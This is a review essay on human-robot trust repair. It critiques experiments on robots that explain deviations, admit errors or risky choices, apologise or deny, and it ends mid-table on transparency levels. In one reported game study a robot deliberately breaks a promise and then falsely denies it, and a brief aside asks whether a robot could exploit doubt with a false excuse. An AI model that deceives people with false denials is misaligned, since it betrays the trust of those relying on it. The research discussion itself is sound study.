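This result is easy to overread. The test compares two differences, each between two groups of about 20. By the usual standards (a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detection), the smallest gap between those differences that the experiment could reliably find is roughly

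2.8 × √(4 / 20.5) ≈ 1.2 standard deviations

of people's change in rating at the outcome. If those changes had a standard deviation of one point, and the false reason had cost the robot an extra half point, the experiment would have missed it about four times out of five. Two real effects could also have cancelled out, with some people forgiving a decision they understood and others resenting the false claim.

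Another problem is that the outcome text told everybody about the state of the riverbed, including those whose robot had said nothing. People whose silent robot succeeded read that the river "had indeed dried up" and that the alternative route had got them there early. In effect, they received the missing explanation just before the final rating, from a source they had no reason to doubt. This may partly explain why the talking robot's lead shrank from 1.0 to 0.8. The earlier shrinkage, from 1.2 to 1.0, may have a similar cause, since participants could not see the river at the turn but came closer to it afterwards.

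The ratings also don't show whether participants' trust was calibrated, only that it stayed high. Participants gave the ratings just after the turn, when nobody could know whether the river was dry, so the explanation must have protected trust equally well whether it was true or false. Whether the robot deserved that trust depends on how good its evidence of dry ground was, which the scenario doesn't specify.

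### Outcome bias or learning from the result?

The outcome affected the ratings more than the robot's talking did. At the end, success raised ratings by 1.6 points and talking raised them by 0.8. People whose silent robot had succeeded therefore rated it about 0.8 points higher than people whose talking robot had failed, although that difference was not significant (p = 0.138). Kox and colleagues had expected talking to matter more than the outcome, partly because people making an omelette in an earlier experiment preferred an expressive robot that made mistakes to a more efficient one. They now suggest that the two results differ because the stakes did, since a dropped egg delays an omelette but the quicksand ended the mission.

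The outcome probably doesn't account for all of the 1.6-point gap. People in the success groups already rated the robot as more benevolent before the turn (p = 0.015) and again shortly before the outcome (p = 0.010). They could not have known how the mission would end, and the researchers had assigned them to groups at random, so the early difference was likely due to chance. The success groups' overall ratings were also higher early on. Their lead averaged 0.6 points across all four measurements and was 1.6 at the last, so it must have averaged about a quarter of a point over the first three. The outcome itself therefore added perhaps 1.3 points, which is still a large effect. The effect on benevolence alone is much less certain, although that gap did widen at the end.

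This resembles outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In the standard demonstration, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to judge medical decisions. In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcomes, students rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

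In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, using a preregistered analysis. Each person saw only one ending, so nobody could adjust their answers to match those they had given for another. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even among participants who said the outcome should not count, the difference was 0.64. The bias is clearly real, and the original study of 20 people does not seem to have exaggerated it.

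But Baron and Hershey distinguish bias from learning. Their readers knew everything relevant that the physician knew, including the 8%, so they could learn nothing new about the decision from the patient's death. When the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is fair evidence that something was wrong with the decision. They compare this to drawing cards. You learn something about a deck by drawing a red card if you don't know how many red cards it contains, but not if you know it is an ordinary deck and you put each card back.

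Participants in the riverbed experiment didn't know how likely quicksand was or how well the robot could judge wet ground. The outcome gave them evidence about both, so it was reasonable to think less of the robot's ability after the quicksand. Consistent with this, the outcome changed ability ratings much more than integrity ratings. Participants also rated whether the robot was competent and honest, not whether it had made a good decision with the information it had. The experiment therefore shows that outcomes strongly affect perceived trustworthiness, but it can't show how much of the effect is bias.

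A proper test for outcome bias would tell participants, before the ending, that the robot had put the chance of quicksand at one in ten and that this estimate was correct. They would show the bias if they still rated the robot's thinking lower after the quicksand than after a dry crossing. The same design could show whether hearing the odds in advance makes people judge more fairly. Hearing them would probably help only partly, because people in the bypass case knew the odds and still showed the bias.

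Kox and colleagues had another reason to expect that a silent turn would make failure more damaging to trust. They cite earlier research in which an automated system's failure reduced trust more when the task also ended badly, an effect that *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) set out to test. In that experiment, however, the automation could fail and the task could still end well, because the person might succeed without its help. At the river, participants depended on the robot, and its turn led directly to success or failure, so there was no separate mistake whose effect on trust the outcome could increase.

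*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a later study of a different kind of message, also suggests that a robot's performance strongly affects trust. Trust rose quickly when the robot succeeded and dropped sharply when it failed. The robot's expressions made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that it was reliable. The share of people willing to let it try again was 90% after one failure and 63% after two.

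### Did listening to the robot cost any effort?

Following a robot's reports about itself takes up some of the attention that delegation was supposed to free. To check this, Kox and colleagues had participants also count red and blue barrels along the way as possible roadside bombs. After each mission, participants rated their mental effort, time pressure, frustration and three other aspects of workload.

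The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the six ratings, or on how accurately they counted the barrels. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The robot spoke only four times per mission, mostly in five-word phrases, and participants had to follow it regardless, so they had nothing to decide when it spoke. Someone supervising five robots, each with its own reasons for turning, would have more to listen to and would have to decide whether to step in. And with 41 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The result supports the claim that a few short messages add little burden, but not the broader claim that transparency in general adds none.

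### Do later experiments agree?

The later experiments mostly use other tasks and other kinds of disappointment, so none is a straightforward replication, but they do suggest that "prevents" is too strong a word. In Webb and colleagues' 2025 firefighting game, trust dropped when the robot declined to come. The fuller explanation did not make that first drop smaller, but it did improve the recovery afterwards. A player who urgently needs help may not care much why it isn't coming. Once the robot is back at work, the reason gives the player grounds for treating its absence as an exception.

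*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Its model treats a person's trust as either high or low and estimates the chance that it changes after each delivery. After a failed delivery, a short explanation usually kept high trust high but did not restore low trust. With a longer explanation, high trust stayed high 74% of the time, slightly less often than with the short one, and low trust became high 10% of the time. The longer explanation also included what the robot was doing to fix the problem, which may be why it could restore trust.

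The two results may differ because of what the robot did after it deviated. The firefighting robot came back and did its job, so players had new evidence in its favour and an explanation that helped them make sense of that evidence. After a failed delivery, the person has only the robot's explanation to go on. If so, an explanation works best when the robot's later behaviour supports it. The riverbed results fit this reading, since a successful crossing restored much of the trust lost when the robot turned silently. This is still a guess, because no experiment here varied both the explanation and the robot's later performance over several missions.

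Two other studies conflict with the two main experiments. A search-and-rescue experiment in the video game Minecraft found no difference in trust between its four ways of communicating. In a driving study, explanations raised trust only when the car gave them before it acted. One of the researchers, Lionel Robert, told DBusiness, in *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much". In the search videos, however, the explanation came in a debriefing and still helped. This conflict is limited, because the experiment with those videos shows only that some late explanations did better than others, and an early one might have done better than all of them.

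Nearly all of this evidence consists of what people say about a robot. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) also measured what people did. They gave some participants an explanation of how a robot would behave, then recorded how much all the participants worked on their own task while the robot operated, on the theory that people who trust a robot will leave it alone. The behavioural results suggested that an explanation can help counteract the effect of seeing a new robot in an unfamiliar place. But the explanation described what the robot was expected to do. Neither the search videos nor the riverbed mission could show whether an operator who has just heard a good reason for an unplanned turn goes back to work or keeps checking on the robot for the rest of the mission, because participants had no way to take over and, at the river, had no choice but to follow.

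## Which reasons restore trust, and which make matters worse?

The riverbed robot and the search robot gave reasons that most people would accept. An honest robot will sometimes have to give a less welcome reason, such as that its sensor failed or that it put the person behind it at risk to save time. Kox and colleagues' error-or-choice experiment compared how people react to these two admissions.

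### A weak sensor or a hurried route

The 44 participants, nearly all Dutch students, played scouts in a simulated military mission. They had to inspect an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible while staying close to a guide that could detect explosives. The guide was a four-legged robot for half of them and a human soldier for the rest. An experimenter in the next room controlled both, although the participants who followed the robot believed it was autonomous.

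On each mission, the guide first steered the participant around an explosive. After its next direction, a second explosive went off a few metres ahead, startling but harmless. The participant rated the guide and walked on before the guide explained what had happened. In the error version, it said, "I failed to advise you correctly" and "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the choice version, it said that it had recommended the quickest route "because we had to keep moving" and "we were losing time". Both versions included "I know this exposed you to danger." Each participant played two missions and heard one explanation in each, in varying order.

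The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows:

| Explanation | Dimension | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

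The explosion lowered ratings of the guide's ability most. After the error explanation, ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity all rose significantly (p < 0.001), with the last two returning almost to their starting levels. After the choice explanation, ability rose (p < 0.001), integrity barely changed (p = 0.539) and benevolence fell further (p = 0.002). Participants also liked the guide about 0.7 points less when it had chosen the risk.

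The experiment had no condition in which the guide said nothing after the explosion. Ability ratings rose by about half a point whichever explanation people heard, but they might have risen as much without one, because participants had by then walked for a while without another explosion. It is therefore uncertain whether the error explanation repaired perceived ability. There is stronger evidence that the explanations affected perceived benevolence. The two versions of the guide had nearly equal benevolence ratings before the explanations and were 1.1 points apart afterwards, although the same amount of time had passed in both missions.

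Participants also rated whether they would take the guide on another mission. The average rating was about 3.0 after the error explanation and 2.5 after the choice explanation, which was not a significant difference. But the ratings varied so much that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more, so this result is poor evidence that people would be equally willing to work with either guide.

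Kox and colleagues found no sign in the ratings that people forgive a human's error more readily than a robot's, or a robot's risky choice more readily than a human's. They had expected both differences because earlier work by Hidalgo and colleagues had suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. However, the human guide was also a figure on a screen that couldn't hear the participant, and people rated its human-likeness at only 2.7 out of 5, against 2.2 for the robot. Each group had only 22 people.

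### Why an admitted choice can cost more than an admitted fault

Participants can't tell from a weak sensor whether the guide cares what happens to the scout, but "We were losing time" is direct evidence that it put something else first. The benevolence items measure whether participants think the guide would act in their best interest, so a lower score after that explanation is close to a correct reading of it.

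This depends on what benevolence means. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes it as acting without egocentric or profit-based motives. The guide did nothing wrong by that standard, since it gained nothing from arriving early. Kox and colleagues use a broader sense, in which a robot can fail a person without being selfish. That sense is more useful for a robot that makes trade-offs, because the scout is just as exposed whether or not the robot acted selfishly.

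The flat integrity rating is harder to explain, because the guide had told the truth. Kox and colleagues suggest that participants had assumed their safety came first and learned otherwise only halfway through the mission, so they may have felt that the guide had held something back. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) also notes, drawing on research on human relationships, that people give more weight to bad news about someone's character than to good news. For example, they remember a student for the one exam he cheated on, but they don't think less of a great mathematician for making an addition error.

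A simpler explanation is that the scripts differed in more than the cause. "I failed to advise you correctly" accepts fault, and Kox and colleagues acknowledge that it may have turned the error explanation into an apology. The guide that chose the fast route admitted the danger but never said it had been wrong. A guide that said "I put speed above your safety, and I shouldn't have" might have recovered more trust. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the cause and the admission of fault separately.

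The choice script also leaves open whether the guide knew about that explosive. A participant who thought it had knowingly led them past a live explosive would judge it more harshly than one who thought it had skipped a check. This may be one reason the choice explanation did not improve perceived ability any more than the error explanation did, although the researchers had expected a deliberate decision to look more competent than a failure.

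Some deliberate trade-offs seem to do little harm, or even some good. In the game by Webb and colleagues, the firefighting robot left players waiting while it helped someone else out of the building. Ratings of its integrity, and of whether it acted as part of the team, rose among players who read that reason and fell among those who read only "I'm busy." The researchers report no significance test for these two items, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, both robots put something above the person's immediate interests, and the one that did so to evacuate somebody fared better than the one that wanted to save time. The robot's priority probably matters more than the fact that it made a choice.

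Kox and colleagues expect that soldiers might understand the guide's decision better than students did, because soldiers train to put the mission first.

### The less welcome statement can be the more useful one

A scout who hears the choice explanation learns to expect risk whenever the team falls behind schedule. The scout can then ask for a slower route or complain to whoever set the priorities. If the guide does rank speed above the scout's safety, a lower benevolence rating is more accurate than the old one. Kox and colleagues similarly argue that both explanations may have helped participants judge the guide more accurately.

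"My sensor was too weak" is also informative, but worrying, because nobody had repaired the sensor. A well-calibrated scout would have trusted the guide's next direction less after hearing it, or at least no more. Instead, participants' ratings of the guide's ability rose. Some of them apparently saw the guide and its equipment as separate. One wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect," and another wrote that the human guide "trusted his device". Kox and colleagues quote these two answers but don't say how many people reasoned this way. The distinction makes sense for a soldier carrying a detector, but less so for a robot, whose sensors are part of what the scout is relying on.

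The choice explanation also left out how likely an explosion had been, how much time the route had saved and who had decided to put speed first. A scout would need all of that to tell a sensible risk from a reckless one. Kox and colleagues would also prefer to tell people the robot's priorities before the mission.

### Causes inside and outside the robot

The guide made a risky choice within its task, but nobody had told it to take another route. The participants were following its directions, and their briefing had asked for both speed and thoroughness. The guide departed only from what they could reasonably expect from a partner with an explosives detector. An operator who says "take the safe route" and sees the robot take the fast one can also object that it disobeyed. This experiment didn't measure the effect of disobedience.

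In *Effects of explanations by robots on trust repair in human-robot collaborations*, Bai and Chen (2024) studied a robot that departed from a person's directive during a navigation task. The robot then blamed a failure of integrity, a failure of ability or external factors, or gave no explanation. According to Webb and colleagues, who summarise the study, blaming external factors repaired trust best and blaming integrity repaired it least. They don't report how large the differences were or whether blaming integrity did worse than giving no explanation. Their summary therefore supports a ranking of reasons, but not the advice that a robot with a bad reason should say nothing.

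The comparison draws on attribution theory, which concerns how people explain behaviour. They may look for a cause inside the actor, such as its skill or motives, or outside it, such as the weather or another person's mistake. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a study of automated health advice, applies this to machines. A machine takes responsibility for a failure if it says it used inaccurate data, but places the cause elsewhere if it points to human interference. The study reviews mixed evidence on whether taking responsibility helps.

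Citing an outside cause can help a robot more when it has deliberately left its route than when it has made a mistake. "The corridor is blocked" clears the robot of blame and also shows that leaving the route was sensible. This may be why the search robot kept the most trust when it cited something in its surroundings. After a mistake, an outside cause can only shift the blame, and it may sound like an excuse. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews work on robot failures, reports that apologies accepting the blame can repair trust better than denials, and that a denial can be worse than no repair attempt at all. Those findings needn't contradict Bai and Chen's, because a wrong delivery makes people question whether the robot can do its job, while a departure from orders also makes them question whether it is still acting in their interests.

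It is also harder to say what counts as "inside" a robot than inside a person, since a robot's priorities come from its developers. *Responsible (use of) AI* says it is unclear whether people attribute a machine's behaviour to good intentions or to its programming. Its example is a rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help and then drives past, because it is on a fixed route it has no authority to leave. "I chose the quick route" and "my developers ranked speed above your safety" could describe the same event, and people might well react to them differently. The studies here didn't compare the two explanations.

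### Why apologies and denials give conflicting results

Many studies compare ready-made responses rather than particular reasons. The responses are usually an apology, a denial, a promise to do better and an explanation, and each has worked well in some experiments and badly in others.

In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a shooting game against a small humanoid robot. The robot promised not to immobilise the player's spaceship, but immobilised it in the third round. It then exclaimed either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!", which made the broken promise look like a slip, or "Yes! You're immobilized!", which made it look deliberate. After the round, the robot either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

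Players then had a chance to immobilise the robot in return. This was an expensive form of revenge, since it earned them 58 points on average, against 90 for the alternative. The percentage who took it depended on both of the robot's statements:

| | Robot apologised | Robot denied it |
|---|---|---|
| **Looked like a slip** | 14% | 29% |
| **Looked deliberate** | 30% | 60% |

In the trust questionnaire at the end, an apology after an apparent slip earned more trust than a denial (3.5 against 2.7 out of 7). After a deliberate act, trust did not differ significantly between the two responses, even though the denial had provoked twice as much retaliation. Sebo and colleagues suggest that players retaliated as an immediate reaction but gave more thought to the questionnaire. By then, the players had also played seven more rounds without the robot immobilising them again.

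Players who heard the robot apologize for the deliberate act were more convinced that it had lied to them than players who heard the denial (6.5 against 5.05 out of 7). The robot had said, "I promised I wouldn't, and I did," which removed any doubt. In both the game and the explosion experiment, admitting a bad motive may have damaged trust because people could no longer assume that the act was an accident.

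In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 400 online participants checked boxes that a warehouse robot had picked. In four of the five groups, the robot brought the wrong box three times out of ten. After each mistake it apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or said nothing, depending on the group. Before the task, participants rated the extent to which they thought the robot could have feelings and other conscious experiences. Apologies worked better among people who gave higher ratings, but the study found no such relationship for promises. Denials also worked better among people who gave higher ratings, but that relationship was not significantly stronger than in the group whose robot said nothing. An average over everyone can therefore hide that an apology works for some people and not for others.

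In the hospital experiment in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, denial seemed to preserve trust best. High trust stayed high 88% of the time after a denial, 83% after a short explanation and 67% after an apology combined with a promise. But denial never restored trust that was already low. The experiment had only 16 participants, who each had 60 deliveries to assign. The robot failed a quarter of those it attempted alone, so the four kinds of message shared at most about 240 failures, and the gap of five percentage points between denial and explanation could easily be chance.

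A closer look at the denials explains part of the disagreement:

| Study | What people knew | What the robot said |
|---|---|---|
| Sebo and colleagues | They had just watched their ship freeze and heard the robot react | It hadn't pressed the button and didn't know how it happened |
| Esterwood and Robert | The number on the box didn't match the order | It had picked the correct box, so something else must have gone wrong |
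| *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* | An administrator had reported a failed delivery | The room information was wrong, or nobody was there to receive the delivery |

The hospital robot's denial offered a specific outside cause that participants had no means of checking. The game robot denied something that players had seen happen, and in one version it had celebrated first. It isn't surprising that the hospital denial did better. The same difference separates the game from the research on people that inspired it. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2004), participants trusted a job candidate more if he denied deliberately misfiling a client's taxes than if he apologised for it, but they hadn't seen him do it. A denial leaves room for doubt only if the evidence does too. (Whether a robot should exploit that doubt with a false excuse is a separate question.)

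The other labels are just as imprecise. The game robot's apology included the words "It won't happen again," so it was also a promise, which the robot kept. The hospital robot's apology also contained a promise, but the warehouse robot only said it was sorry. *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, an online experiment with 743 observations, is better designed to separate these elements. It compares an apology that accepts the blame, one that puts the blame elsewhere, a denial and no attempt at repair.

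Researchers also measure different aspects of trust, which can affect what they find. If Kox and colleagues had asked only about ability, the two explanations would have looked almost equally good, with final ratings of 3.0 and 2.8. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023), 51 people solved a puzzle with an industrial robot that eventually gave a wrong instruction. General trust fell from 85 to 64 out of 100, with no significant difference between an instruction that broke the rules of the puzzle and one that was merely wrong. Yet people rated the robot's purpose, which covers its motives and intentions, lower after the rule-breaking instruction (3.05 against 3.38 out of 4). The reason for that difference is unclear, because Roesler had intended one failure to be easier to understand than the other, but participants didn't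 find it significantly easier.

### What happens when it keeps going wrong

A robot that chooses its own methods will surprise people more than once. In another experiment, *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert tested a robot's apologies, denials, explanations and promises after repeated trust violations. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), none of these fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations. Webb and colleagues suggest that the robot may have erred again before people had time to recover.

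Their warehouse experiment seems to contradict this, since it found no clear sign that the robot's responses became less effective with repeated mistakes. Esterwood and Robert measured how much trust changed from just before each mistake to just after the robot's response. The change was slightly less negative at the second mistake than at the first, by 0.14 points (p = 0.02), and letting the effect of each response vary between mistakes did not fit the data significantly better (p = 0.29). They also conclude that apologies and denials remain effective after several mistakes among people who attribute conscious experience to the robot. That conclusion rests on a supplementary figure, and the pattern may not be stable, because a model that let it change between mistakes came fairly close to fitting significantly better (p = 0.07).

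Both experiments' findings could be right, because one concerns the level of trust and the other concerns each change in it. Suppose every mistake lowers trust by one point and every apology restores 0.6 points. The third apology then works as well as the first, but it leaves trust 1.2 points below where it began. If apologies also become less effective with repetition, as other research reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* suggests, trust falls faster.

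Promises carry an extra risk. When the warehouse robot said "I'll do better next time" and then brought another wrong box, it broke its word as well as making a mistake. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that trust drops more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler kinds of repair. The hospital experiment couldn't detect this because each delivery involved a robot with a different name, so no robot had to keep its promise.

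All of these repeated violations were mistakes, and repeated deviations may affect trust differently. An operator whose robot leaves the route three times, each time for a reason that checks out, may come to expect it and stop losing trust. But if the robot gives a blocked corridor as its reason every time, the operator will start to suspect that the robot is the problem. Completing tasks successfully between explanations also helps restore trust. In the hospital model, a successful delivery turned low trust into high trust 21% of the time, about twice as often as the best explanation did.

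## When should the robot explain, and how much should it say?

Listening to explanations takes attention, so an operator whose robot leaves the plan several times an hour may lose track of the mission even if the robot gives a good reason every time. Designers therefore have to choose when the robot speaks and how much detail it gives. Experiments on timing mostly favour a short explanation given before the person has to act on it. There is much less evidence for any particular amount of explanation.

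### Four rules for a search robot

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, compared four rules for explaining departures from a plan. Their 60 participants, mostly university students, watched a video feed from a robot searching a partly collapsed building in Minecraft. They marked victims, blockages and new openings on a paper floor plan. The study used a Wizard of Oz setup, in which a trained researcher steered the robot and replied to participants' text messages with scripted phrases. Each participant did two 20-minute missions, each with four blockages and four unexpected openings that gave the robot reasons to leave the route it had agreed with the participant.

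The researchers randomly assigned 15 people to each rule:

- **Always explain:** the robot volunteered a reason for each deviation and answered further questions.
- **Explain if asked:** the robot gave a reason only on request.
- **Primed questioning:** the robot followed the same rule, but the participant had started the training conversation by asking it a question.
- **Never explain:** the robot still sent status updates, but answered requests for a reason with "sorry, I am unable to help you with that".

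Chiou and colleagues added primed questioning because most people in a pilot never asked the robot anything. A robot that explains only on request may explain very little. Asking also takes more effort than receiving the reason automatically, which a person only has to notice and read. To ask, they have to work out what they need to know, phrase and send the question, watch for the reply and read it.

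Trust, workload and the share of victims that participants recorded correctly did not differ significantly between the four groups. Neither did map accuracy (p = 0.136), which was the measure of shared situation awareness, meaning the team's common grasp of where the robot is, what surrounds it and what it will do next. Participants whose robot always explained drew more accurate maps than those trained to ask questions (p = 0.020), but four groups allow six such comparisons, and a strict correction for six would require a p-value below about 0.008. The maps of participants whose robot always explained were also not significantly better than those of participants whose robot never explained.

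Even if the difference in map accuracy is real, it may show that asking questions distracts people rather than that explanations help them. The training led people to ask more about the robot's status and location, but not to ask "why" more often. They may have spent more time typing and less time drawing.

The result for trust is also inconclusive. With 15 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The trust scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes a scoring method that gives totals from 2 to 34, with lower totals meaning more trust, but reports an average of 2.83 and calls this moderate.

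Chiou and colleagues suggest that explanations made so little difference partly because participants could usually see the cause of a deviation on the video feed. When a robot turns round in front of a pile of rubble, an explanation adds little. In the riverbed case, however, the robot turned before the river came into view, and the robot that explained itself kept much more of the participants' trust than the silent one.

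### Is a moderate amount of explanation best?

Chiou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a moderate level of explanation, from a robot that also volunteers information, best supported performance and situation awareness. They base this mainly on two regressions, which relate the messages sent during a mission to how well the team did. In the regression for map accuracy, *x* explanations during a mission change the predicted score, in percentage points, by

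8.65*x* − 3.80*x*²

This curve peaks at 8.65 / (2 × 3.80) ≈ 1.1 explanations. Compared with giving no explanations, the predicted score is about five points higher at the peak and about eight points lower with three explanations. The curve for finding victims peaks at 1.0. A "moderate" level therefore means about one explanation in 20 minutes.

However, the researchers counted only answers to "why" questions as explanations. They counted reasons the robot volunteered as "pushed" information, together with routine updates such as which room came next. A robot that always explained had up to eight deviations to explain in each mission, yet by this count it gave fewer explanations than a robot that people had to ask. Designers can't use the regressions to decide how many reasons a robot should volunteer, because the regressions don't separate those reasons from routine updates.

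The curve may also reflect differences between participants more than the effect of the explanations. Someone who asks "why" three times in a mission has probably already lost track of the robot, while someone who asks once may be paying close attention. Because participants chose how often to ask, the experiment can't separate these differences from the effect of the answers.

The two regressions also give conflicting results on pushed information. Map accuracy was highest when the robot sent a moderate number of messages, although this curvature narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The curve for finding victims is lowest in the middle, which contradicts the claim that a moderate amount was best for performance. Both analyses treat 120 missions as independent when only 60 people took part, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

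The regressions are weak evidence for moderation. The paper's practical advice is for the robot to volunteer its reasons and let people ask for more. This is sensible, mainly because people in the pilot rarely asked.

### Before or after the action

Lionel Robert's remark that explanations after the fact don't seem to do much is based on a driving study, *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019). In a simulator at the University of Michigan, 32 people each took four drives in a self-driving car. On each drive, the car did something unexpected but reasonable three times. On one drive it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, on another it explained within a second afterward, and on another it gave no explanation. On the remaining drive, it gave a reason and asked for permission.

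People gave the car the highest trust ratings when it explained in advance, significantly higher than when it said nothing (p = 0.013), explained afterwards (p = 0.018) or asked permission (p = 0.04). The average rating for the two drives with an explanation, early or late, did not differ significantly from the rating for silence (p = 0.482). In this experiment at least, explaining raised trust only when the explanation came early.

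As in the riverbed case, however, the car announced its action along with the reason. A passenger who hears "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead" also learns that the car is about to turn, and that warning may account for some of the benefit.

A second problem is that the car faced different events on each kind of drive, according to the paper's list. When it explained in advance, it slowed for an oversized vehicle, avoided traffic and stopped for an approaching police car. When it explained afterwards, one event was a lane change to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly. An event like that could well lower trust regardless of what the car says or when.

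When people ranked the four drives by trust, they placed the car that asked permission about as high as the one that explained in advance. But they rated the car that asked permission as less intelligent (p = 0.041), perhaps because it seemed unable to decide for itself. Frequent requests would also undo much of the benefit of goal-oriented delegation.

### Waiting until the next decision

The best time for a robot to speak after making a mistake may be later than one would expect. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had people follow a robot to a meeting room in a virtual office. The robot either went straight there or took a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or find their own way, for example by following the exit signs.

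In the emergency, 71% of participants whose robot had taken the direct route followed it, compared with 24% of those whose robot had taken the detour. Some robots that took the detour tried to repair trust by apologising for taking so long or promising to be a better guide, either on arrival at the meeting room or after the alarm. Both messages significantly increased following when given after the alarm (p < 0.001), but neither did when given on arrival. Saying "This exit is closer" after the alarm also worked.

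The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one (p = 0.003), but the late apology did not differ significantly from the early one (p = 0.089). With 34 people in each apology group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 34 percentage points or more, so the timing of apologies may matter too. The promise's wording also changed, from doing better "next time" to doing better "this time". Robinette and colleagues suggest that the new wording worked because a promise about the current emergency is more definite than one about a situation that may never arise.

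Another possible reason is that participants felt committed to a negative opinion of the robot. Between the early message and the alarm, they had to answer whether it had done a good job, and they wrote that it had not. The results also cover only the 319 people, out of 450 valid submissions, who could identify the robot's message afterwards or had received none. A message that many people miss would do less good in practice than these results suggest.

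None of the messages explained the detour. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, came closer to testing explanations by varying the reason the robot gave for following it. Their robot also took a roundabout route to a meeting room. When the alarm sounded, it pointed to one exit while a crowd of computer-controlled characters ran towards another. About 60 people received each message:

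| The robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

In the most informative comparison, twice as many people followed the robot when it gave a useful reason, that it was heading to the closest exit, as when it made a plain request (p = 0.018). Both groups received a polite message at the same moment, so courtesy and contact cannot explain the difference. The experiment does not rule out that any reason would have helped somewhat, because the results for "because I am a robot" and the closest exit did not differ significantly.

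Both exits were equally far away, so following the robot was not necessarily the right response. *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) likewise links the timing of trust repair to a dangerous tendency to trust robots to do more than they can.

The driving and evacuation experiments suggest that a message helps most when the person can still use it, either to prepare for what the robot is about to do or to decide whether to follow it. Some results don't fit this pattern. The search robot's explanations helped even in a debriefing, and Webb and colleagues found that the benefit of explaining a refusal appeared only later. These experiments are hard to compare directly because some measured ratings and others measured whether people followed the robot. A debriefing may improve someone's opinion of the robot without changing what they do in the next emergency.

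### Explaining before the work starts

A robot could also describe its rules at the briefing, before any deviation. *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) tested this with 60 people who played the video game Snake while watching a small toy robot cross a map. Everyone had to press a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on the space map. Half were also told that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares.

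People who watched the robot less could play the game better, so the game measured neglect tolerance, which is how long a supervisor leaves the robot unwatched. The term originally meant how well a robot keeps working without human attention. Comparing the two can reveal overtrust, as when a supervisor ignores a robot for ten minutes but it can work alone for only five.

Explaining the robot's rule had no significant overall effect on how well people played or how much they said they trusted the robot. On the first two maps, people who had heard the rule pressed more keys and lost fewer games, but these differences had disappeared by the third map. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation helps while a robot is new, and that experience later replaces the explanation.

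That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The effect of the explanation varied significantly between maps, for both key presses (p = 0.045) and lost games (p = 0.014). But the two groups did not differ significantly on any single map, although one figure caption describes the difference in key presses as significant. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the effect may have faded because the third map was different rather than because people had got used to the robot.

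The explanation didn't seem to make people careless, since they noticed the robot's errors about as quickly whether or not they had heard the rule. But it did affect how they interpreted an error. People who knew that the robot was supposed to avoid comets gave it higher malfunction ratings after it hit one than after an error-free run. Those who hadn't heard the rule gave ratings in between. Similarly, if people are told only that the robot will take the bridge, they could see a justified deviation as a fault. It would be safer to tell them that the robot will take the bridge unless it finds a faster crossing.

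### Three levels of detail

In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which sorts what a robot can tell its operator into three levels. According to *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), they drew on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, a framework that describes agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions, and Lee and See's account of purpose, process and performance.

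*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes what each level contains. The messages below are examples for a search robot that has left its planned corridor.

| Level | What the operator learns | Example message |
|---|---|---|
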